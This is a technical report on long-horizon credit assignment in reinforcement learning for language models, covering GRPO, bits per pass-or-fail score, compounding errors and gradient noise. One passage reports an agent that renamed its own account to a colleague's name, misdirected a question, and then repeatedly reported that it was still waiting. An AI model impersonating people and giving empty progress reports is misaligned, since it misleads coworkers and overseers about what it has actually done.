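# Long-horizon credit assignment in language-model training: why short tasks dominate and what longer tasks would cost

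## How language models learn from trial and error, and what makes a task long

Long-horizon credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long task caused its final result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and changes its behaviour to score higher. Reinforcement learning is now a major stage of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a software repair, a program scores the result, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the model. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is an episode, also called a rollout or trajectory.

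When an episode runs to hundreds of steps, training has to judge all of them by the one score at the end. Long episodes also take more compute to generate, delay the score and fail more often. These problems favour training on short tasks, although much of the work people would like to hand to AI systems takes hours or days.

### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, runs the model over a huge body of existing text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, written θ) to reduce the loss

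$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came at position $t$. The loss falls when the model gives that token a higher probability. Each position in the text therefore comes with its own correct answer, and a document of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 of them.

Reinforcement learning has no such answer key. Supervised learning supplies a target response, whereas evaluative feedback only grades the response the learner gave (Barto, 1995, *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*). The grade may be just success or failure, and it doesn't indicate what the learner should have done instead, so the learner has to try alternatives and compare their grades.

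### The training loop

Training by reinforcement starts from the pretrained model, often after some further training on worked examples, and repeats four steps.

The model first generates episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. For a mathematics problem, an episode is one long piece of text containing the reasoning followed by the answer. For a software repair, an episode is a series of turns. In each turn, the model writes a response, such as a command to open a file or run a test, and the environment (here a computer with the faulty code on it) sends back the output, which the model reads before it responds again. The model draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so attempts at the same task differ and can be compared.

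A scoring program then grades each episode. In the simplest case, it returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the repaired code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A single score given at the end of an episode is called an outcome reward, while a score given for an intermediate step is called a process reward.

The third step converts scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an episode or action did than expected, and it can be negative. The fourth step changes the model's parameters to make actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. The episodes used in one update form a batch. The updated model then generates a new batch, and the loop repeats.

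### The policy gradient

The rule behind the fourth step is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, which here means the language model. Let τ be an episode in which the model took actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, each in a situation $s_t$ made up of everything in the text so far, and let $R(\tau)$ be its score. In its basic form the rule moves the parameters in the direction

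$$g = R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model assigned to the action it took, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The rule adds these directions over the episode and multiplies the sum by the score.

A short derivation shows why this works. Training aims to maximise the average score, $\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the current model produces episode τ. The gradient is $\sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla P_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$, this equals the average of $R(\tau) \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$ over episodes that the model itself generates. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the model's choices and terms for the environment's replies. The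 reply terms do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves the formula above. Training therefore requires no mathematical description of the environment, such as a test suite or a website, as long as the episode ends in a score.

With scores of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the basic rule makes every token of a passing episode more likely, while failing episodes contribute nothing to the update. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the score, which is an estimate of the model's average score. A baseline that does not depend on the episode's own actions leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the model's probabilities always sum to one and so the log-probability gradients average to zero. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less erratic and gives failures a negative weight.

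### Scoring episodes against each other

One way to obtain a baseline is to train a critic, a second model that predicts the final score from an unfinished episode. A cheaper way is to attempt the same task several times and use the average of the attempts. This is the idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in its work on the mathematics model DeepSeekMath in 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the model in training, and the group comparison does away with it. For a group of $G$ episodes on one task with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of episode $i$ is

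$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and only the first attempt passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The first episode gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. Other results for a group of four follow in the same way:

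| Passes out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If all four attempts pass or all four fail, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Some software divides by the number of episodes minus one, which would change the example's +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.50 and −0.50.

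Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts end the same way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. When two of four attempts pass, the division doubles each attempt's difference from the mean. When one of 64 passes, it multiplies the difference by about eight, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on the model.

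In practice GRPO adds two restraints to the update, neither of which changes how it computes the advantages. The episodes come from a slightly older copy of the model than the one being trained. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the probability the current model gives a token to the probability the older copy gave it. The first restraint is to clip this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much in a single update. The second, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its statement of the objective, is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

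The method gives every token in an episode the same advantage, which is its important feature for long tasks. If the passing solution in the example is 10,000 tokens long, all 10,000 get +1.73, including those in any false start the model later abandoned. Every token in the three failures gets −0.58, even in steps that were sound.

### The credit assignment problem

The problem of credit assignment is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the problem of delayed scores. Anderson's *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986) credits Sutton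 with naming the two parts of credit assignment. In chess, the temporal problem is to find which move in a game deserves the credit, and the structural problem is to find which parts of the learning system were responsible for that move. In this literature and in this report, "credit assignment" on its own means the temporal problem.

Pignatelli and colleagues cast it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome "from a finite amount of experience". For a single action the usual measure of that influence is the step-level advantage

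$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average final score when the model continues from situation $s$ as usual, and $Q(s, a)$ is the average final score when it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. If the model passes 30% of the time from some point in a repair, and 50% of the time once it has opened the right file, opening that file has an advantage of +0.2. The trainer observes only one continuation from each point, not these averages. The group comparison gives the whole episode one number rather than estimating the values at each step.

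That crude rule can still reinforce the right choices, because errors in the credit cancel over many episodes. Suppose the model runs the existing tests before editing the code in half of its episodes, and that doing so raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score is then 0.5. Episodes with the early test run score 0.1 above that on average, and those without it score 0.1 below, so training makes the early test run more common. A choice that makes no difference, such as the name of a temporary variable, appears equally often in good and bad episodes, so its credit averages out to zero. But any single episode scores either 1 or 0, which is 0.5 away from the average and five times the size of the effect. Averaging out that noise takes many episodes, and training has only a finite number.

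*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes equal credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes but becomes less informative as episodes lengthen. If a repair fails because of one wrong command in turn 3, dozens of correct turns after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. The survey also distinguishes two forms of the problem. In a mathematics solution, the situation is the text so far, each action is a token, and the trainer has to determine which tokens or passages led to the answer. In work with tools, the natural action is a whole turn, so the trainer has to determine which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn did. Tool use is also harder because the environment's replies can vary from one attempt to the next and part of its state, such as the contents of files that the model never opened, stays hidden.

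### What "long" means

Researchers use "horizon" for the length of a task or an episode, and they measure it in units that do not convert into one another. The number of tokens measures how much text the episode contains and largely determines how much computation it requires. The number of turns, in which the model acts and the environment responds, is closer to the number of decisions that share the credit. Wall-clock time determines how long the trainer waits for a score. Human working time, the time a skilled person would need for the same task, describes the task's difficulty but does not directly measure the episode. The evaluation organisation METR uses human working time for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time.

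A task can be long by one measure and short by another. When a model types one command to start an eight-hour simulation, it adds eight hours to the task but only one turn and a few dozen tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives two contrasting cases from tests of AI agents, meaning models that act through tools. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench instead sets a wall-clock time limit of up to eight hours.

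An episode can also be long because the agent fails. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, because repeated errors can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "horizon" for the number of decisions a task requires. For training, the realised length is what matters, because the trainer spends compute on every token of an episode, wasted or not, and has to spread the credit over all of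 them. Here, "horizon" therefore means the length of an episode, with the unit stated.

Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing a long horizon with a long context, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Software around the model can summarise or discard earlier text so that a long task fits in a short context. The horizon stays the same, and training must still assign credit to decisions whose text is no longer in the context.

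### How episodes grew

In the preference training of 2022 and 2023, which taught models to give answers people liked, an episode was a single reply of about 500 tokens, according to Zhang. A reward model trained on human comparisons of answers scored each reply. Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers then lengthened episodes to between 10,000 and more than 30,000 tokens for hard competition problems, though easy school problems still took about 500. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. Episodes grew longer again with agents, reaching 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one setup built on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

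Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* estimated that training on mathematics and code used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and that the tasks people were then proposing for the next generation of training would use 1 million to 100 million. Zhang's survey, which covers literature up to July 2026, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for agent training, so published work has reached only the bottom of the proposed range.

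The later calculations use three example tasks of different sizes. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and assume the model generates 50 tokens per second.

| Task | Tokens per episode | Generation time at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 10,000 | 200 seconds |
| Software repair | 100,000 | 33 minutes |
| Multi-day project | 10,000,000 | 2.3 days |

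The times don't include compiling code, running tests or other tool use, and they are calculated as if the model wrote every token. In real agent work, some of the text is tool output, which a model reads much faster than it writes. At roughly 2,000 tokens a turn, the rate in the SWE-bench setup, the repair would take about 50 turns and the project about 5,000. The mathematics problem takes one turn, and a thousand attempts at it would use as many tokens as one attempt at the project.

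## How little one pass-or-fail result tells the model

For the same number of tokens, the mathematics problem yields a thousand scores and the multi-day project yields one. Information theory provides a way to measure this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability $p$ conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it happens, so less likely events convey more information.

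### Bits per token

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A language model typically chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. If it knew nothing about the text, learning which token came next would give it about 16 bits. Once it knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. Ord estimates that only about 3 bits per token remain late in pretraining, because the model can by then predict much of the text from what came before. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit, however many tokens the model wrote to get it.

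For the three example tasks, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Task | Tokens per episode | Bits from pretraining on as many tokens | Bits per token from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 10,000 | 30,000 | at most 0.0001 |
| Software repair | 100,000 | 300,000 | at most 0.00001 |
| Multi-day project | 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | at most 0.0000001 |

Ord puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The upper figure assumes episodes of a million tokens, his guess at how much OpenAI's o3 model wrote per task in METR's tests. The figure of 3 bits per token is also uncertain. Ord checks it by dividing the storage in GPT-4's parameters, about 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, and again gets 3. But this counts all the computer memory that the parameters occupy. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking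 Machines, 2025) cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters would store only 0.2 bits per training token, and the ratio for the mathematics problem would fall from 30,000 to 2,000, which is still large.

### The most informative success rate

A score is worth a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model fails 99% of its attempts, one more failure is hardly news. The average over both outcomes is the binary entropy,

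$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the success rate. It equals 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, 0.08 at 1% or 99%, and 0.01 at 0.1%. When the success rate is 1%, a pass does convey 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts. The symmetry of the formula also makes high reliability slow to train, as Ord points out. A model that already passes 99% of the time gets as little information per attempt as one that passes 1% of the time.

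Supervised learning, by contrast, gives the model more information the worse it performs. When a task's answer is a single token, seeing the right token conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the model's success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, roughly that of blind guessing over a large vocabulary, the right token conveys 17 bits, while a pass-or-fail score conveys about 0.0002 bits on average. The two convey the same amount at a 50% success rate, and above that the score conveys more.

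Reinforcement learning looks less efficient when success rates are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Pretraining follows power laws, which suggests that raising success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A score conveys about half a bit or more when the success rate is between 10% and 90%. That range fills 80% of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, but only 19% of a logarithmic axis from 1 in 100,000 to 1. A model that almost always fails a task at first would therefore have to make most of its progress on the logarithmic scale while its scores convey very little. Individual tasks need not follow the power law, but the argument explains why developers want a decent success rate before reinforcement learning begins.

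Information is also only a rough guide to how much the model will improve. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) approximates the rise in a task's success rate after one update as $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a success rate of one third. It gives 0.081 at a success rate of 10% but only 0.009 at 90%, although the entropy is the same. The approximation is idealised, but it makes sense that the model has little to gain from a task it nearly always passes.

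### How success falls as steps add up

Lengthening a task spreads the pass-or-fail bit over more tokens and usually lowers the success rate. Suppose a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $q$. The success rate is then $p = q^n$. With 99% reliability per step, the model passes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

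A low success rate has a further cost under the group comparison, because a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. All $G$ attempts at a task pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At 1,000 steps the success rate is 0.000043, so the chance that a group of 64 contains a pass is about 64 × 0.000043, or 0.28%. Only about one group in 360 contains both passes and failures.

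| Steps, at 99% each | Success rate | Average bits per score | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 | nearly all |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 0.28% |

A score on the 10-step task gives less information than a score on the 100-step task because the model passes the 10-step task too often. The information per score drops quickly when tasks are longer than a few hundred steps.

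Li and colleagues also calculated how many attempts it takes, on average, to see both a pass and a failure. If the first attempt passes, it takes an average of $1/(1-p)$ more attempts to see a failure. If it fails, it takes an average of $1/p$ more to see a pass. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding the first attempt gives $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, 100 at 1%, and about 23,000 for the 1,000-step task.

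Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are common even in training on short mathematics problems. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on batches of 256 problems with eight attempts each, and the share of attempts that contributed to the update never reached 60%. At first the model failed nearly everything, and all-fail groups peaked near 95%. By iteration 1,000 the share of attempts that contributed had fallen to about 20%, partly because the model now solved many of the problems every time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar run on the MATH dataset in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced identical scores, rising from 54% early in the run to 62% late in it.

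Discarding these groups keeps them out of the batch but doesn't recover the compute used to generate them. The training method DAPO replaces them with new tasks, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO does so only after the model has finished every attempt.

### When the steps are not independent

The formula $q^n$ assumes that reliability stays constant and that any error makes the whole task fail. Both assumptions can be wrong, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than $q^n$.

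Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, its chance of an error-free run would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns, but that chance fell below 50% within 15. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing before answering did not. For models without such reasoning, errors make further errors more likely, so the formula, which assumes constant reliability, overestimates their chance of completing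 a long task without error.

An agent that can recover from errors is more likely to succeed. It can run the tests, notice that an edit broke something and undo it. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of fatal errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and success over 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. Compounding magnifies any such improvement in reliability. Sinha and colleagues measure this effect by the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln q$, where $q$ is the reliability per step. For $s$ = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

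METR's data offer a test on more realistic work, although the data measure length in human working time rather than in steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of work that a task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive substance,

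$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The model also predicts that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as $T_{50}$, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the 50% length 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% lengths were roughly a fifth of 50% lengths across models.

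Ord later gave up the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted the METR data with a second parameter $k$,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k},$$

for which $k = 1$ means a constant hazard and a smaller $k$ means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model came out below 1, typically around 0.6, and people at about 0.37, as reported by Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The difference is large for tasks far beyond $T_{50}$. On a task ten times as long, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.1%, whereas $k = 0.6$ gives 6%. If those rates applied to each task of that length, about 6% of groups of 64 would be mixed in the first case and 98% in the second.

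The falling hazard does not prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve even if the hazard on each task is constant. This matters for training because the group comparison repeats a single task and so depends on the success rate for that task. An average success rate of 6% could come from a few tasks that the model nearly always solves and many that it never solves, in which case mixed groups would be rare.

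*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a split of this kind. The researchers trained agents on 3,200 software repairs, a type of task on which one of their models averaged about 84 turns. Before training, their smaller model solved 99% of 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of 1,771 hard ones, for an overall average of 11%. If every task had that success rate, 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. With the actual split, at most about 3% do. Reinforcement learning with the group comparison still helped, but only by 4 to 5 percentage points on the researchers' tests.

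### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning on long reasoning often takes a model from weak to strong performance on one kind of task within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, far faster than pretraining improves any particular skill. If progress depended only on the number of bits the model receives from each result, this training would hardly work.

One explanation is that the bits from pretraining and the bits from a pass-or-fail score concern different things. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting whatever comes next, and most of that has no bearing on whether the model can repair software. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A pass-or-fail score provides far less information, but that information bears directly on the goal.

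Training on scores also filters out irrelevant choices, because the credit they receive averages out over repeated attempts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised training on a worked solution has no such filter. Nothing marks which parts of the solution matter, so the model has to learn them all.

The other part of the explanation is that a pretrained model already contains many ways of approaching a problem, so training only has to make the good ones more common. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a short proof about selection to show that having little information does not limit the size of the improvement. Choosing the best of eight training runs introduces at most three bits of information about the scoring, but a single bit can separate a perfect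 candidate from a poor one.

The argument also implies that pass-or-fail training works only if the model already produces the good behaviour occasionally and the remaining change is small. A randomly initialised network could not learn English from pass-or-fail scores on essays, because it would never write a passing one. Pretraining has to supply most of the information first.

Hou and colleagues trained two models on two kinds of task, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on successful attempts by a much larger model. Supervised training was ahead by 5.6 points where the initial success rate was 11%, by 4.0 points where it was 16%, and by 2.0 points where it was 43%. At 53%, reinforcement learning was ahead by half a point. These are only four comparisons, and the supervised data came from a stronger model, but the pattern is what one would expect if pass-or-fail scores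 become useful once the model often succeeds.

### How small the learned change can be

If scores contain little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store what the model learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and replaces it with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are thin, trainable matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then has about 3 million trainable parameters.

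Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of training the whole model on two sets of mathematics problems. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The bit count predicts both results. One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt, which is about a tenth of the adapter's trainable parameters. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from only 5.3 million episodes, or at most 5.3 million bits.

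Schulman's article also proves the 1-bit limit more formally. A policy-gradient update $G$ is the advantage multiplied by a direction in parameter space. The direction depends on the model and on the text it wrote, but not on how the task scores that text. All information about the scoring rule $R$ therefore enters through the advantage:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}).$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the scoring rule, given everything that happened earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of model size or episode length. If the model never passes, the entropy is zero.

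Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. The reinforcement learning run covered 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Each attempt's score carried at most one bit, so the model received up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits that the 13 parameters occupy.

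The result is easier to explain if the model already had the knowledge needed to solve the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have mainly changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. These experiments all used mathematics, so they don't show how large a change an agent would need before it could manage a long project.

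A change to a model can be hard to find even if it takes little space to store. The investment firm Bridgewater reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning with very few parameters often gives poor results because the scores are sparse. Its researchers first trained a model without limiting the parameters, then trained a small adapter to imitate it token by token, which compressed the change to a few kilobytes.

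### Getting more than one bit from an episode

A task can return more than pass or fail. If a repair has to satisfy 20 tests, the number of passes can take 21 values, which could convey up to 4.4 bits. A 32-bit number could in principle convey 32 bits, but in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Partial credit has another advantage under the group comparison, because it can separate attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and two others gave credit for overlapping words. Training raised average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks from 9% to between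 27% and 31%. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when success was measured by exact matches. This is probably because graded scores differ more within a group, but the experiments did not establish that and covered only one small model.

The score leaves out much of the information in an episode. For example, a failed program may print an error message that names the faulty line. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows such messages to the model and has it predict the tokens of its earlier attempt again. The model then learns to make these better-informed predictions without the message, which gives it a target for every token.

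Hou and colleagues add information from outside the episode. When every attempt in a group fails, a stronger model writes several short alternatives from some point in one of them, and the model in training tries to finish the task from each. The model in training then learns from the alternatives that led to a pass. This raised the success rate on the medium software tasks to 25%, compared with 11% for the group comparison alone.

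The 1-bit limit is therefore specific to one way of training. Schulman also notes that it may apply only to policy gradients, and that an algorithm that learned to predict its environment could learn more from each episode.

### What the count means for long tasks

The limit on information holds for policy gradients with pass-or-fail scores. A model that always fails learns nothing from its scores, and at a given success rate, the information per token is inversely proportional to the length of the episode. But a small amount of information can still produce a large improvement when the model is already close to succeeding. The information count also leaves out noise in the updates, which affects how much of that information training can use.

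Ord suspects that this shortage of information will limit how broadly models improve. Next-token prediction trained models on thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, and the models gained abilities that surprised even their developers. Reinforcement learning may make models much more capable in the areas developers select while adding little elsewhere. Experiments on mathematics alone cannot test this hypothesis.

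Comparing the tokens per bit of short and long tasks is more useful for choosing between them than comparing either with pretraining. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 bits to learn and the model passes half its attempts. Training would use at least 100 million tokens on mathematics problems, a billion on software repairs and 100 billion on multi-day projects. If mathematics problems can teach the skill, they need a thousandth as many tokens as projects. The projects are worth the extra tokens only for what short problems cannot test, such as whether a design chosen on the first day still works on the third.

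## Why training gets noisier as episodes grow longer

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a score. How much it actually learns depends on noise. Noise is the difference between the update computed from one batch and the update that an unlimited number of episodes would give. When every action in an episode receives the same score, longer episodes make this noise worse. The theorems suggesting that long tasks need hardly more episodes than short ones concern learners that work quite differently from a language model trained by policy gradient.

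### Rewarded mistakes and punished good moves

When every action in an episode gets the same credit, training rewards mistakes in episodes that pass and punishes good moves in episodes that fail. If an early mistake lowers an agent's chance of passing from 50% to 40%, 40% of the episodes containing it still pass, and training on those episodes makes the mistake more likely.

The errors cancel over enough episodes, but more slowly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an episode contains $H$ independent choices, each between two equally likely options, and the model passes half the time. If all the choices matter equally, switching one of them can change the chance of passing by at most $1/\sqrt{H}$, because together the choices can't account for more than the total variance of the pass-or-fail score. That limit is 14 percentage points for 50 choices and 1.4 points for 5,000. Episodes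 with the better option therefore pass at most 57% of the time with 50 choices and 50.7% with 5,000, so in the longer episode a single score is hardly better than a coin toss for identifying the better option.

### How fast the variance can grow

A standard calculation limits how fast the noise grows. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, apply it to episodes with one final score. With $z_t$ as shorthand for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the basic policy-gradient rule for a single episode reads

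$$\hat g = r \sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t,$$

where $r$ is the score and $H$ is the number of actions, which for a language model means tokens. The calculation assumes that the score lies between 0 and 1 however long the episode is, and that the average of $\|z_t\|^2$ never exceeds some constant $C$.

The variance $V$ is the average of $\|\hat g\|^2$ minus $\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Since $r^2$ is at most 1, the average of $\|\hat g\|^2$ is no larger than the average of $\|\sum_t z_t\|^2$. Multiplying out this square gives $H$ terms of the form $\|z_t\|^2$ and a cross term for each pair of actions. The cross terms average to zero because, whatever happened earlier in the episode, $z_t$ averages to zero over the actions the model might take next. What remains is at most $C$ for each action, so

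$$V \le CH.$$

The variance therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the actual variance grows nearly linearly, assuming that the score depends only weakly on any one action and that the terms $z_t$ are roughly uncorrelated.

When the environment gives a reward at every step and training sums them, standard bounds grow with the cube of episode length. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total can reach $H$ and its square $H^2$, so the same calculation gives $H^2 \times CH = CH^3$. This faster growth does not mean that feedback along the way makes learning noisier, because much of it comes from the units. A total that can reach $H$ also allows a larger true gradient. Dividing the total by $H$ brings it back to between 0 and 1, and the linear bound applies again.

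### The noise scale and the size of the batch

Variance matters only in relation to the gradient it obscures. Popular optimisers such as AdamW, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, also largely ignore the gradient's overall size, so the direction is what counts. The noise scale expresses this ratio:

$$\nu = \frac{V}{\|g\|^2} \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent episodes divides the variance by $B$. Wei and colleagues measure how well the resulting update points in the right direction by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles. For an unbiased estimate, the expected value is approximately

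$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A batch equal to the noise scale gives a similarity of 0.71. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles the similarity when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but adds little when the batch is much larger, because the similarity is already close to 1.

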